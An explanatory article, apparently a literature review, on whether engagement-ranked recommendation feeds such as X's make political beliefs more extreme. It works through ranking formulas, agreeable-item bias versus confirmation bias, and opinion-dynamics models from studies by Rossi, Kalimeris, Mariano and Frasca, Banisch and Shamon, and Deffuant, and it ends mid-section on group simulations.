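# How recommendation feeds that favour agreeable items can make beliefs more extreme

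## How a feed selects items and what an extreme belief is

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or news articles a person sees, and in what order. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all use one to produce the feed, the list a user scrolls through. Critics worry that these systems show people too much of what they already agree with, and that this makes their political beliefs more extreme. Most people know this as the filter-bubble hypothesis. Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, call it the personalisation-polarisation hypothesis, where personalisation means selecting items using data about the individual user or the user's group.

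The worry that the internet makes beliefs more extreme is older than ranked feeds. In the early 2000s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the internet made it easy for like-minded people to find each other, and that people who mostly hear arguments for their own side come to hold it more strongly, which drives political camps apart. The internet activist Eli Pariser extended the worry to software in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, arguing that a system that infers people's interests from their past behaviour shows them more of the same, in "an endless you-loop". But according to Keijzer and Mäs, a 2015 study of Facebook users by Bakshy and colleagues found that ranking narrowed what people saw considerably less than their own choices did. Keijzer and Mäs do not think this settles the matter, because users also influence one another and a small push can tip a whole network,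 much as one more degree turns water at 99 °C into steam. Their reply is fair, but it shows only that a small effect of ranking could matter.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

Platforms' recommendation systems are broadly similar but differ in detail, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A quick first step, called candidate generation, cuts the available items down to a manageable pool. A machine-learned model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each item in the pool. Engagement means any action the platform can record immediately, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or a minute of watching. The software sorts the pool by these predictions, which is called engagement ranking, and makes some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen. Companies care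 about advertising revenue and about users coming back, but they rank by engagement because, unlike those outcomes, it can be measured for each post.

The predictions are based mainly on behaviour, both the user's own and other people's. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes the inference: people with property x have engaged with content of type y, so another person with property x probably will too.

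X has published much of its code, which makes its For You feed a convenient worked case. In the description that X (2026) released in May, candidates come from two places. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The rest come from strangers, and the system finds them by turning the user's history into one list of numbers and every post into another, then retrieving the posts whose numbers match the user's best. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A neural network then predicts the probability of fifteen actions for each remaining post, and a weighted sum turns these into one score:

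score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, replies and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones, so a post that the user would probably report ranks lower. The code then applies further multipliers to the score. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a single post through the 2025 version of the code, which gathered some 1,700 candidates per request. A reply by someone the user did not follow had its score multiplied by 0.75 for being a reply and by 0.75 again because the user did not follow its author, which left 0.5625 of the original. These multipliers are defaults that X can override in production. The audit also found 30 ranking weights that were all set to zero by default, as X left the working values out of the release.

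The weights can change which of two posts ranks higher. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights X published in 2023 as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In an invented example, the model gives one post a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a retweet and 10% of a like, for a score of 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. A second post, with chances of 1%, 3% and 20%, scores 0.265 and ranks lower. In August 2026 X published a new reply weight of 5.0. If the predictions and the other two weights stay the same, the scores become 0.16 and 0.18, and the second post ranks higher.

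Facebook adopted a sum of the same kind in 2018, with an extra adjustment for how close the user is to the person posting. YouTube ranks by expected watch time.

Experiments usually compare recommendation feeds with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Twitter worked almost entirely this way until 2016. Experimenters like the chronological feed because it doesn't rely on predictions of engagement. It is still not a neutral sample of what is on the platform, since the user chose the accounts and the people behind them choose what to share.

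### Agreeable-item bias and confirmation bias

The scoring formula has no term for agreement. Bekavac and Mayer found a label in X's 2025 code that marks posts as left, right or neutral, but no filter, multiplier or model input in the release used it. A feed can still lean towards the user's views, because if the user and similar users have mostly liked posts from one side, the model will predict more likes for posts from that side. Some research systems explicitly score agreement. For example, the news recommender in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) adjusts each article's score by how well its political stance fits the user's.

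Agreeable-item bias is a platform's tendency to select a larger share of items that match a user's leaning than the pool of available items contains. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 items in the pool match the user's leaning, and the feed shows 100 items, of which 70 match. The bias is the selected share of 70% minus the available share of 50%, or 20 percentage points. If 700 of the 1,000 items had matched, the same feed would have no bias, because both shares would be 70%.

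The size of the bias depends on which posts are counted as available. Suppose half of all posts on the platform agree with the user, as do 65% of posts from accounts the user follows. If 70% of the posts in the user's feed agree, the bias is 20 points relative to the platform but only 5 points relative to the chronological feed, and both figures are correct. The bias can also be negative, because people reply to posts that annoy them, and some evidence from X suggests that ranking can favour disagreeable posts.

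Confirmation bias belongs to the user. It is a person's own tendency to choose what fits an existing belief, or to find it convincing. Psychologists call the second half biased assimilation. Lord and colleagues showed in 1979 that people given the same inconclusive evidence could come away more extreme, because they accepted what suited them and picked holes in the rest. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, turned this into a formula. Let x be a person's support for a position, between 0 and 1, and let s be the average support among the person's sources. Let w be the weight the person gives to the existing opinion, and b the strength of the bias. The new opinion is

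x′ = (w·x + xᵇ·s) / (w + xᵇ·s + (1 − x)ᵇ·(1 − s))

Suppose someone's opinion is 0.6 and their sources are perfectly balanced (s = 0.5), with w = 1. Without bias (b = 0), the opinion moves to 0.55, towards the middle. With b = 2, it moves to about 0.62, and repeated exposure eventually moves it to 1. Because balanced sources can lead to an extreme belief, such a belief alone is not evidence that a feed has been slanted.

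Clicks are not much better evidence, because the two biases can leave the same trace. Imagine two users who each see 100 items:

- The first has a balanced feed, 50 agreeable items and 50 disagreeable ones, and clicks on 14% of the agreeable items and 6% of the others. That makes 7 clicks and 3.
- The second has a feed of 70 agreeable items and 30 disagreeable ones, and clicks on one item in ten regardless of its slant. That also makes 7 clicks and 3.

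The first user's tilt comes entirely from confirmation bias and the second's entirely from agreeable-item bias, yet their click records are identical. A researcher also needs to know what each feed displayed. Even that may not be enough, because people pay more attention to the top of a list. If someone clicks on the first, third and sixth of ten posts, as in an example from the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, those clicks reflect both the person's taste and the posts' positions. A feed with equal numbers of posts from both sides will still produce lopsided clicks if the agreeable posts are at the top.

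One way around the problem is to look at what the system recommends before the user has made any choices. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign, uses the recommendations at the first step, with no viewing history, as a baseline. It then estimates how each watched video shifts later recommendations. In ordinary use, the system's choices do not stay separate from the user's. The first user's clicks become data for the model, which then predicts more clicks on agreeable items, so the next feed is no longer balanced. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay therefore calls "is it the algorithm or the users?" a false choice.

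### Measuring extremity and polarisation

Belief balance is what a person holds for a position minus what they hold against it, written as a signed number. Someone with five arguments for a plan and three against has a balance of +2. The balance widens when it moves away from zero in either direction. Extremity is how far one person's belief lies from the neutral point. Belief polarisation is growth in the distance between two groups' beliefs. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, with warmth often rated from 0 to 100.

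These can occur separately. In an invented example, Ruth and Tom support opposing parties and disagree about closing a city centre to cars. Over a month, both read mostly arguments for closing it, along with many insults between the parties.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's belief balance | +2 | +5 |
| Tom's belief balance | −4 | −1 |
| Ruth's extremity | 2 | 5 |
| Tom's extremity | 4 | 1 |
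| Distance between their beliefs | 6 | 6 |
| Warmth gap between parties, each of them | 30 | 50 |

Both balances moved by three in the same direction, which made Ruth more extreme and Tom less extreme. If each of them represents a group, there was no belief polarisation, because the distance between them is still 6, but affective polarisation rose by 20 points. A researcher who studied only Ruth would find radicalisation, while one who measured only the distance would find no change.

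Dandekar and colleagues call a process polarising if it increases the total disagreement between connected people. To calculate this total, they take the squared difference in opinion between every two connected people, weight it by the strength of their tie and add up the results. The total can be small for two hostile camps with few ties between them, so Dandekar and colleagues also consider a version that counts every pair in the population. Their main measure is better suited to radicalisation, in which existing groups grow more extreme, than to alignment, in which people with mixed views sort themselves into two coherent factions.

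### The four links

The filter-bubble hypothesis is really a chain of four claims:

1. **Selection.** The platform selects agreeable items more often than the supply would.
2. **Consumption.** The user reads or watches them.
3. **Belief change.** The user's belief moves outward as a result.
4. **Feedback.** The changed belief alters the user's behaviour, which alters the next selection.

Each link needs its own evidence. For example, a slanted selection may not lead to slanted reading. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms. People also read things without clicking on them, so the second figure understates consumption, but a count of the items in a feed still does not measure what users read.

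Theories disagree most about how consumption changes belief. In what Keijzer and Mäs call reinforcement models, people who hear from their own side pick up new arguments for it and become more extreme. In rejection models, people move closer to those they resemble and away from those they find too distant. A feed full of agreeable items then has a moderating effect, because it prevents encounters that would have pushed people towards the extremes. Simple averaging models don't support the idea that agreeable feeds make beliefs more extreme either. Dandekar and colleagues proved that if people just average their neighbours' opinions with their own, total disagreement across the network's ties never rises, however like-minded the neighbours are.

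Field evidence does not settle which model is right. Keijzer and Mäs describe one large experiment in which content from the opposing political camp made people feel less hostile towards that camp but did not change their political opinions. In another, content far from people's own views made those views more extreme, as a rejection model predicts. In a third, researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for about a month before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left moved further from the average opinion of their own party, which suggests that Facebook had been keeping them closer to it, but their views of President Trump became no less extreme.

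A ranking model has access only to behaviour, so a change in belief affects the feed only if it changes behaviour. If Ruth's belief moves from +2 to +5 but she clicks exactly as before, the change won't affect her next feed. Conversely, someone who clicks on agreeable headlines out of habit may see their feed narrow month after month while their opinion stays the same.

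## A news aggregator that learns from clicks

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled one of the simplest feedback loops that clicks can create. The model has one user, one issue and a news aggregator that shows one article at a time and counts clicks. Its long-run averages can be calculated by hand, so it is easy to see what makes opinions more extreme and how much of the effect depends on the assumptions.

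### The user and the aggregator

The user's opinion o lies between −1 (fully against) and +1 (fully in favour), with 0 as the neutral point. The starting opinion o₀ also acts as a lasting prejudice. Each article takes a position p of either +1 or −1, with nothing in between. After each article the opinion becomes

o(t+1) = αo₀ + βo(t) + γp(t)

The weights α, β and γ measure the influence of the prejudice, the current opinion and the new article, respectively. They add up to 1.

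The user also decides whether to click, with probability

½ + ½·o·p

A user with an opinion of 0.2 clicks on 60% of positive articles and 40% of negative ones. This confirmation bias affects only what the user clicks on. Rossi and colleagues assume that seeing the headline is enough, so the user absorbs every article shown equally, clicked or not. If the aggregator showed both sides equally often, the articles would pull the user's opinion equally in both directions, so any skew in what the user absorbs must come from which articles the aggregator selects.

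For each side, the aggregator divides the number of clicks so far by the number of articles it has shown from that side. It then shows an article from the side with the higher ratio with probability 1−ε and from the other side with probability ε. If the ratios are tied, it picks a side at random with equal probability. With ε = 0.05, 95% of the articles come from the leading side. If the available articles were split evenly, that would be an agreeable-item bias of 45 percentage points. The remaining 5% let the aggregator detect changes in the user's taste.

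### Where the opinion settles

In simulations, one side nearly always ends up with a clear lead. Let m be the average position of the articles shown. If the positive side leads, m = (1−ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε, and if the negative side leads, m = −(1 − 2ε). In the long run the average opinion ō stops changing, so it has to satisfy ō = αo₀ + βō + γm. Since 1 − β = α + γ, this gives

ō = (αo₀ + γm) / (α + γ)

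Take a user with a mild positive prejudice, o₀ = 0.2, and let α = 0.1, β = 0.8, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. If the positive side leads, m = 0.9 and the opinion settles around (0.02 + 0.09)/0.2 = 0.55. Under balanced selection, m = 0 and the opinion settles around 0.10.

The balanced feed makes this user milder than they were at the start, since half the articles argue against them. With selection, the user therefore ends up 0.45 more extreme than with a balanced feed, but only 0.35 more extreme than they were originally.

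The long-run opinion is a weighted average of the prejudice and m, so when the agreeable side is in the lead, the opinion moves outward if the prejudice is milder than m. Here that applies to everyone between −0.9 and 0.9. This is compatible with Dandekar and colleagues' proof that averaging with one's neighbours never increases total disagreement, because neighbours hold opinions somewhere along the scale, while these articles all sit at its ends. An agreeable article is always at least as extreme as the user, so averaging with it pulls the user outward.

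The aggregator's long-run click rate is ½ + ½·m·ō, or about 0.75, compared with 0.50 under balanced selection. If the user's opinion had stayed at 0.2, the same selection would have produced a rate of 0.59. So 9 of the 25 extra percentage points come from matching the user's existing taste, and the other 16 come from the change in opinion. The aggregator only compares two ratios and, unlike recommenders that plan ahead, has no estimate of how an article will affect the user.

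When a user's prejudice is neutral, the whole gain in clicks comes from the change in opinion. Rossi and colleagues simulated such users with 116 combinations of weights. The click rate rose from 50% when articles had no influence to about 90% when the prejudice had no influence.

### Locked in on the opposite side

The same user can also end up with the negative side in the lead. Then m = −0.9 and the opinion settles around (0.02 − 0.09)/0.2 = −0.35. The user started out mildly supporting the position and now opposes it more firmly than they once supported it.

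A couple of chance clicks can start this. The aggregator begins by showing one article from each side in random order. About one time in six, the user in the example clicks on the negative article and ignores the positive one. Negative articles then have one click from one showing and positive articles have none from one, so the aggregator shows negative articles 95% of the time. Two negative articles in a row are enough to take the user's opinion below zero. From then on the user actually prefers negative articles, and further clicks tend to keep the negative side ahead.

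This is worse for the aggregator too, as it ends up with a click rate of 66% instead of 75%. Its occasional positive articles don't reveal the mistake, because by now the user's opinion is about −0.35 and the user clicks on only a third of them. A researcher who arrived at this stage would find someone with negative opinions, a negative feed and a history of clicking on negative articles, and would naturally conclude that the feed had followed the user's taste.

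An early lead does not always last. In one published simulation, negative articles dominated at first and positive ones later took over. But either side can keep its lead if the prejudice lies between −(γ/α)(1 − 2ε) and +(γ/α)(1 − 2ε), since the long-run opinion then has the same sign as the leading articles. For the weights above, the limits are ±0.9. If the prejudice counts twice as much as a new article (α = 0.2, γ = 0.1), they shrink to ±0.45. Rossi and colleagues checked this second case with 1,000 simulations of 5,000 articles for each of many prejudices, and the results matched the limits closely. In most of their simulations, the opinion ended up more extreme than the prejudice.

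### Randomness as a remedy

Raising ε makes the selection more random. For the same user, the formulas give:

| Share of articles from the leading side | Opinion if positive side leads | Click rate | Opinion if negative side leads | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.55 | 75% | −0.35 | 66% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 70% | −0.30 | 62% |
| 75% | 0.35 | 59% | −0.15 | 54% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 50% | 0.10 | 50% |

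More randomness makes opinions milder but reduces clicks, and no value of ε avoids the trade-off. The first increases in randomness lose more clicks and moderate the opinion less than later ones. When the positive side leads, cutting its share of articles from 95% to 75% lowers the opinion by 0.20 and the click rate by 16 percentage points. Cutting it from 75% to 50% lowers the opinion by another 0.25 and the click rate by 9 points. To rule out a lasting lead for the negative side, the aggregator would have to take at least 40% of this user's articles from the side that gets fewer clicks.

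De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe an even simpler loop, without any prejudice. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and the system recommends an item at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and an item at 0 to everyone else. If each item has a weight of 0.1, two users who start at 0.48 and 0.52 reach about 0.17 and 0.83 after ten items and keep moving towards 0 and 1. The system can counter this by replacing some recommendations with items drawn at random from the whole range. In a simulation with 100 users, adding more random items reduced both polarisation and engagement.

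Mixing in random items helps only a little. If a fifth of the items are random, the items shown to a user above 0.5 still average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is also the user's long-run opinion. De Pasquale and colleagues call randomisation crude because many random items won't interest the user. They suggest that the ranking should guarantee each viewpoint some minimum exposure, using items that suit the user in other ways. For example, a football fan might get the opposing argument from a footballer. This should lose fewer clicks than random selection, but the system must be able to identify each item's viewpoint.

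### Preference amplification

In the aggregator model, the user's prejudice keeps pulling their opinion back, so the opinion stops at 0.55. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) examines a user without this pull. The paper studies taste, meaning the probability that someone likes an item, not beliefs.

Like X's system, their recommender gives every user and every item a list of numbers. A standard technique called matrix factorisation scores an item for a user by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The recommender converts this score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. A score of 0 means 50%, and positive scores mean more. It then selects items at random but favours those with high scores, and a steepness setting determines how strongly it favours them.

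The key assumption is that users drift, meaning they are more likely than the system predicts to like items with positive scores, and less likely to like items with negative scores. For example, the system predicts a 62% probability that a user will like an item with a score of 0.5. With a sensitivity of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the actual probability is 79%. The system receives more likes than predicted and raises the score. But the user's probability of liking the item then exceeds the new prediction too, so the prediction is always too low.

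Kalimeris and colleagues proved that preferences grow stronger with every average update under three conditions:

- The user drifts in this way, however slightly.
- The system starts with some estimate of the user's taste, so the user's list is not all zeros.
- The items are varied enough that no feature is just a fixed combination of the others.

The system is at rest only when the user has no preferences at all, and the slightest preference moves it away from that state. If the features are also uncorrelated across items, every non-zero score moves further from zero without changing sign.

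Choosing items almost at random does not prevent this, because the proof holds as long as every item has some chance of selection. In this model, the user drifts outward after any item with a non-zero score, whereas in Rossi and colleagues' model, balanced articles cancel out. Much of the conclusion is therefore already in the assumption, and whether real users drift this way is an empirical question.

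Kalimeris and colleagues simulated the loop with 100,000 invented items and with real film and song ratings. The system increasingly recommended the 5% of items most similar to the user's initial taste, and it did so faster when the selection was steeper. They also simulated a catalogue in which between 0.1% and 1% of the items were problematic. If a user had some initial affinity for these items, their share of the recommendations kept growing however rare they were. Ordinary items with similar features led the user towards them.

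Three of the four researchers worked at Facebook, and the team tested a remedy on Facebook's live video recommender. They selected users for whom more than 25% of the videos shown over a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For three weeks, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treated users saw fewer and fewer of these videos compared with the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2% overall. Facebook presented this as evidence that reducing harmful exposure can also improve engagement.

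This result is encouraging about the remedy, and it shows that a system can show people less of what it predicts they will like without reducing engagement. But the experiment did not test preference amplification, because it did not measure whether the recommender had changed anyone's taste in the first place, or whether taste changed back. It also concerned borderline nudity, which is very different from political argument.

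### When the loop is stable

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with systems whose output affects their next input, such as thermostats and autopilots. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, applied it to an extension of the aggregator model with many users and several topics. Users influence each other, their opinions on one topic affect their opinions on others, and each has an inner belief that pulls them back. The platform chooses recommendations to minimise a running cost. The cost falls when recommendations match opinions, which stands in for engagement, and rises with:

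- polarisation, here the square of each opinion and so really a measure of extremity;
- deviation from the opinions people would hold without recommendations;
- exposure, meaning how strongly the platform pushes.

If E, P, D and X are the weights on engagement, polarisation, deviation and exposure, and are the same for every user and topic, the simplest condition for a stable loop is

P + D > E² / (4X)

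With P = D = 0.5 and X = 1, the engagement weight E has to stay below 2 to guarantee stability. Because E is squared in the condition, doubling it requires four times as much penalty on polarisation and deviation to keep the guarantee. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a platform that breaks it may still be stable.

Mariano and Frasca showed in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) that several things can go wrong outside the safe range. In one of their examples, it is optimal for the platform to recommend items more than twice as extreme as the user's current opinion, and opinions grow without limit. In another, the platform can get ever closer to the best possible result, but no policy reaches it. Real opinions can't grow without limit, so the first example is best read as a warning that a platform could optimise its stated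 goal perfectly and still make people's opinions more extreme, even though that goal penalises extremity.

Staying inside the safe range can be difficult in practice, because the best policy may require the opinions of everyone in the network even to choose an item for one person. A third paper, Mariano and Frasca's *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), develops policies that use only some of this information but perform less well. All this work assumes that the platform can observe opinions directly and knows who influences whom, whereas a real platform observes clicks.

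### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, the aggregator is the only influence on the user apart from the prejudice. If half of the articles in the worked example came from elsewhere and were balanced, the average position would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and the opinion would settle around 0.33 instead of 0.55. But outside sources need not be balanced. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people who mostly talk to like-minded friends may keep drifting apart even if a platform diversifies their feeds. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out social influence.

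Every article in the model is about the same issue, so only an article's position can make the user click. The side that gets more clicks also receives a 95% share, whether it wins by 51% to 49% or by 90% to 10%. In a real feed, an article on another subject might outrank both sides, and a slight political preference would affect the selection less. The click formula also leaves out the replies that annoying posts attract.

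**Influence by headline alone.** Rossi and colleagues call this assumption conservative. They argue that if people were influenced only by the articles they read, confirmation bias would skew what they absorb even further. But whether the assumption is conservative depends on what happens when someone doesn't click. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), only clicked items influence the user, and after an ignored item the user's opinion drifts back towards where it started. With this update rule, the user in the worked example settles around 0.52 under the aggregator's 95% selection and at 0.20 under balanced selection. The user still becomes more extreme, but selection accounts for a difference of 0.32 instead of 0.45, so the headline assumption isn't conservative in this case.

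Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also considered users who notice their opinion changing and respond by clicking less. If the platform always recommends the same position, users who gradually stop clicking return to their original opinion. Users who cut back only after drifting too far end up within whatever tolerance they have set, and can keep using the platform. Both strategies require users to notice the drift, and they work because the model assumes that people left alone go back to their old opinion.

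The aggregator model assumes that every article has the same influence on every user, so an article at +1 pulls as hard on a firm opponent as on a supporter. In *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026), a recommendation's influence fades with its distance from the user's opinion, so more extreme recommendations can move users less. With one of the paper's settings, a group that starts out neutral moves to 0.7 if the platform keeps recommending items at 0.7, but stops near 0.05 if the items are at 0.9. In the second case there are two stable states, and only groups that start above about 0.55 reach 0.9.

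This result depends on the formula treating a rejected recommendation like a neutral one, which pulls the opinion towards zero. If rejected items left opinions unchanged, the group would move slowly towards 0.9. Still, Grünter and colleagues reasonably argue that moderate people may reject extreme items, which would weaken the outward pull in the aggregator model.

The assumption that items take only two values matters most, because it makes nearly every agreeable article more extreme than the user. If the aggregator could show someone at 0.2 an article that is also at 0.2, the same formula would leave them where they are. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates 500 users and content with 21 evenly spaced positions from −1 to +1. Users in this model watch content for longer if it is on their side, especially if it is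 extreme, and the longer they watch, the more it influences them.

The outcome depended on users' starting opinions. When most users began near the middle, opinions became more extreme as the system relied more on past engagement and less on chance. At the strongest settings, the average squared opinion rose by 69% and the spread of opinions by 34%. When the population was already split into two camps, both measures fell. Half of each item's score came from its popularity with all users, so everyone tended to get the same viral items, which may help to explain the fall. In one run, an item at 0.1 went viral and drew most of the population towards it.

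Davidson and Ye also varied the number of positions on offer. Offering a wide range did little to change opinions, and when there were only a few, including neutral content reduced both polarisation and extremity. So a loop can make people more extreme when moderate items are available, but only if something else, such as longer watch times, favours the extreme ones. The aggregator model doesn't need this because it offers only extreme items.

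## Beliefs as a balance of arguments, in one reader and in a population

Suppose someone reads 50 items about an issue, and each has a 60% chance of supporting one side. On average, 30 items support that side and 20 oppose it. If each supporting item counts as +1 and each opposing item as −1, a reader who adds them up has an expected belief balance of +10, while the opinion of a reader who averages them settles around +0.2. After another 50 items from the same feed, the expected sum is +20, but the average is still around +0.2.

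Rossi and colleagues' news aggregator served a reader who averages the items they see. Such a reader's opinion can't be more extreme than the most extreme item, so moderate items keep it moderate. A reader who adds up arguments has no such limit, and enough mild arguments can make their belief very firm. Chance also affects a sum more than an average. Even if the 50 items came from a balanced supply, they would rarely split 25 to 25, and their sum would be about 5.6 from zero on average, compared with 0.11 for their mean.

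Adding makes sense when each item contains something new. Twenty different reasons to support a plan may well persuade someone more than one reason heard twenty times. Psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s observed that discussion can strengthen whatever view a group started with, and one explanation was that members learn new arguments for it from each other. Mäs and Flache built this explanation into a simulation in 2013, as Banisch and Shamon (2022) recount in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*. Each simulated person holds a set of arguments, and the person's opinion is the belief balance of those arguments.

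### Measuring biased processing

In *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, Banisch and Shamon (2022) used a 2017 online experiment with 1,078 people in Germany to estimate how selectively people accept arguments. Each participant read seven arguments for and seven against one of six ways of generating electricity, such as coal or offshore wind. They rated how persuasive each argument was, and gave their attitude to the technology on a nine-point scale before and after reading. Most supporters and most opponents found the arguments for their own side more persuasive. The difference in ratings was largest among people at the ends of the attitude scale.

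The model simplifies this to four arguments on each side, so the belief balance o runs from −4 to +4. A reader who comes across a new supporting argument believes it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βo))

For an opposing argument, the minus sign in the exponent becomes a plus. β is the strength of the bias. With β = 0, readers believe half of all new arguments. With β = 0.5, a reader at +2 believes 73% of new supporting arguments and 27% of new opposing ones.

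A balanced set of arguments affects this reader in two ways. Someone at +2 already holds more of the supporting arguments, so more of the opposing ones are new, which pulls the balance towards zero. The bias pushes it outward. Together they give an expected change of

2·tanh(βo/2) − o/2

where tanh is a function that roughly equals its input near zero and levels off at 1. For the reader at +2, the expected change is −1 without bias, −0.08 with β = 0.5 and +0.33 with β = 0.8. Close to the neutral point, the outward push is about βo and the inward pull is o/2, so balanced arguments make people more extreme once β exceeds 0.5.

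The model fits the data best with β at about 0.5, almost exactly the tipping point. The estimates for gas and biomass were clearly lower, while those for coal, solar and both kinds of wind power were slightly higher. The same balanced reading could therefore make people more moderate on one topic and more extreme on another, which may be why earlier experiments on biased assimilation disagree. Banisch and Shamon speculate that the bias is stronger on coal, wind and solar because people have been arguing about them for longer.

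The participants had volunteered for an online panel, so they don't represent the German population, and another formula might fit their answers better. A simulation by Banisch and Shamon gives the estimate some further support. The simulated population got its arguments partly from peers and partly from a balanced outside source, and it closely reproduced the spread of opinions in the survey when β was set to values compatible with the estimate.

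### A reader who never runs out of arguments

With only eight arguments, a supporter soon has nothing left to learn from their own side. Deffuant, Keijzer and Banisch, in *Regular access to constantly renewed online content favors radicalization of opinions*, removed this limit. Their model works as follows:

1. The reader starts with a prior leaning, which may be zero, and knows no arguments.
2. In each round, the reader sees four arguments. Those they already know have no effect.
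3. The reader believes each new argument with the probability given above, based on the current belief balance.
4. Each believed argument permanently adds +1 or −1 to the balance.

In the offline setting, which represents newspapers and television, there are 12 arguments in total and each round presents two from each side. In the online setting, all four arguments in each round are new and come at random from a balanced supply. There is no recommender, and in the main comparison the reader doesn't favour agreeable items when choosing what to read.

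Deffuant and colleagues measured extremism as the gap between the reader's chances of believing a supporting and an opposing argument. At 0 the reader is equally open to both sides, and at 1 they believe everything from one side and nothing from the other. For readers with no prior leaning, the average after ten rounds was:

| Strength of bias (β) | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
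| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.96 |

Offline, extremism hardly changed after the first four or five rounds because the reader had run out of new arguments, but online it kept rising. With the bias that Banisch and Shamon estimated, the online reader became almost completely closed to one side when the supply of arguments was balanced.

This comes partly from the number of arguments and partly from chance imbalances between the two sides. The offline reader gets exactly two arguments from each side per round, whereas the online reader can get three or four from the same side by chance. If readers had no bias and believed half of what they read, their balances would have a standard deviation of 1.7 offline and 4.5 online. With exactly balanced rounds, the online figure would be 3.2.

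Chance also largely decides which side the reader ends up on. In one example, readers began with a slight prior leaning of +0.5, which made their average attitude 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. After ten rounds, the average was 0.08 offline and 0.18 online. The online average is modest because many readers had become opponents despite their initial leaning, cancelling out many of the supporters.

Deffuant and colleagues then let the reader prefer agreeable items, using a second parameter, γ, that works like β but affects what the reader looks at. They note that a platform's selection algorithm would have much the same effect. For a reader with a balance of +5 and β = 0.25, ten items from a balanced selection add 2.8 to the balance on average. With γ = 0.2, 73% of the items are agreeable, and ten items add 5.1. Raising the share of agreeable items from 50% to 73% therefore nearly doubles the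 speed at which this reader becomes more extreme, but the reader would become more extreme even with a balanced selection.

### Why abundance matters, and when it would not

*How opinions get more extreme in an age of information abundance* (Deffuant, Keijzer and Banisch, 2025) presents a later version of the model in which readers can change their minds about individual arguments. The supply is fixed, with equal numbers of items for and against, each worth 0.3. The reader repeatedly picks an item at random, possibly one they have seen before, and decides afresh whether to believe it. With β = 0.5, attitudes stayed moderate when there were 10 items and usually became extreme when there were 100.

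With five items on each side, the balance cannot exceed 1.5. Even at that limit, the reader believes 32% of the opposing items they pick, so they soon move back towards the middle. With 50 items on each side, the balance can reach 15, where the reader believes only about one opposing item in 1,800.

Whether a neutral reader stays near the middle depends on a simple product. If there are N items, each worth v, the middle becomes unstable when

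N · v · β > 4

If each item is worth 0.3 and β = 0.5, this happens at about 27 items. Banisch and Shamon's tipping point, β = 0.5, is the same condition for eight arguments worth 1 each.

The result also depends on how much weight people give each item as the number of items grows. If v falls in inverse proportion to N, the product in the condition stays the same and abundance has no effect, because the reader is averaging again. Deffuant and colleagues took β from a survey in which people read 14 arguments, and applied it to a supply of 100. The survey can't show whether the bias or the weight per argument would be the same for someone who had read that many. Real feeds also often repeat arguments, so it is doubtful that most topics have 50 distinct ones on each side.

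The number of items available can matter even for readers who average their opinion with what they read, if they consider a narrower range of opinions as they become more extreme. Deffuant and colleagues tested this with a bounded-confidence model, in which people ignore any item too far from their own opinion and move halfway towards each of the others. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the greatest distance at which an item still has an effect falls from 0.4 for a neutral reader to 0.19 at an opinion of 0.5 and 0.02 at 1. With 10 items spread at random, the gaps between them are often wider than this limit, whereas with 100 there is nearly always a slightly more extreme item close enough to move the reader. After that move, the moderate items are too far away to have any effect. Extreme attitudes were considerably more common with 100 items, but this effect vanished when the limit was the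 same at every opinion.

Removing extreme items from the feed keeps most readers moderate in the bounded-confidence model, but in the argument model it only delays the shift to extreme beliefs, because moderate items add up too.

Deffuant and colleagues acknowledge that both processes remain speculative until experiments confirm them. They also point out that few people read this much about any one issue. If a tenth of the population became extreme in this way, an ordinary opinion survey might not detect it.

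### When groups move apart

People hear many arguments from each other, and a population can behave differently from a single reader. Banisch and Shamon simulated groups of up to 1,078 people with four possible arguments on each side. In every round, people met in random pairs, and one told the other whether they believed a particular argument. The listener adopted that view with a probability that depended on how well it fitted their existing balance of arguments.

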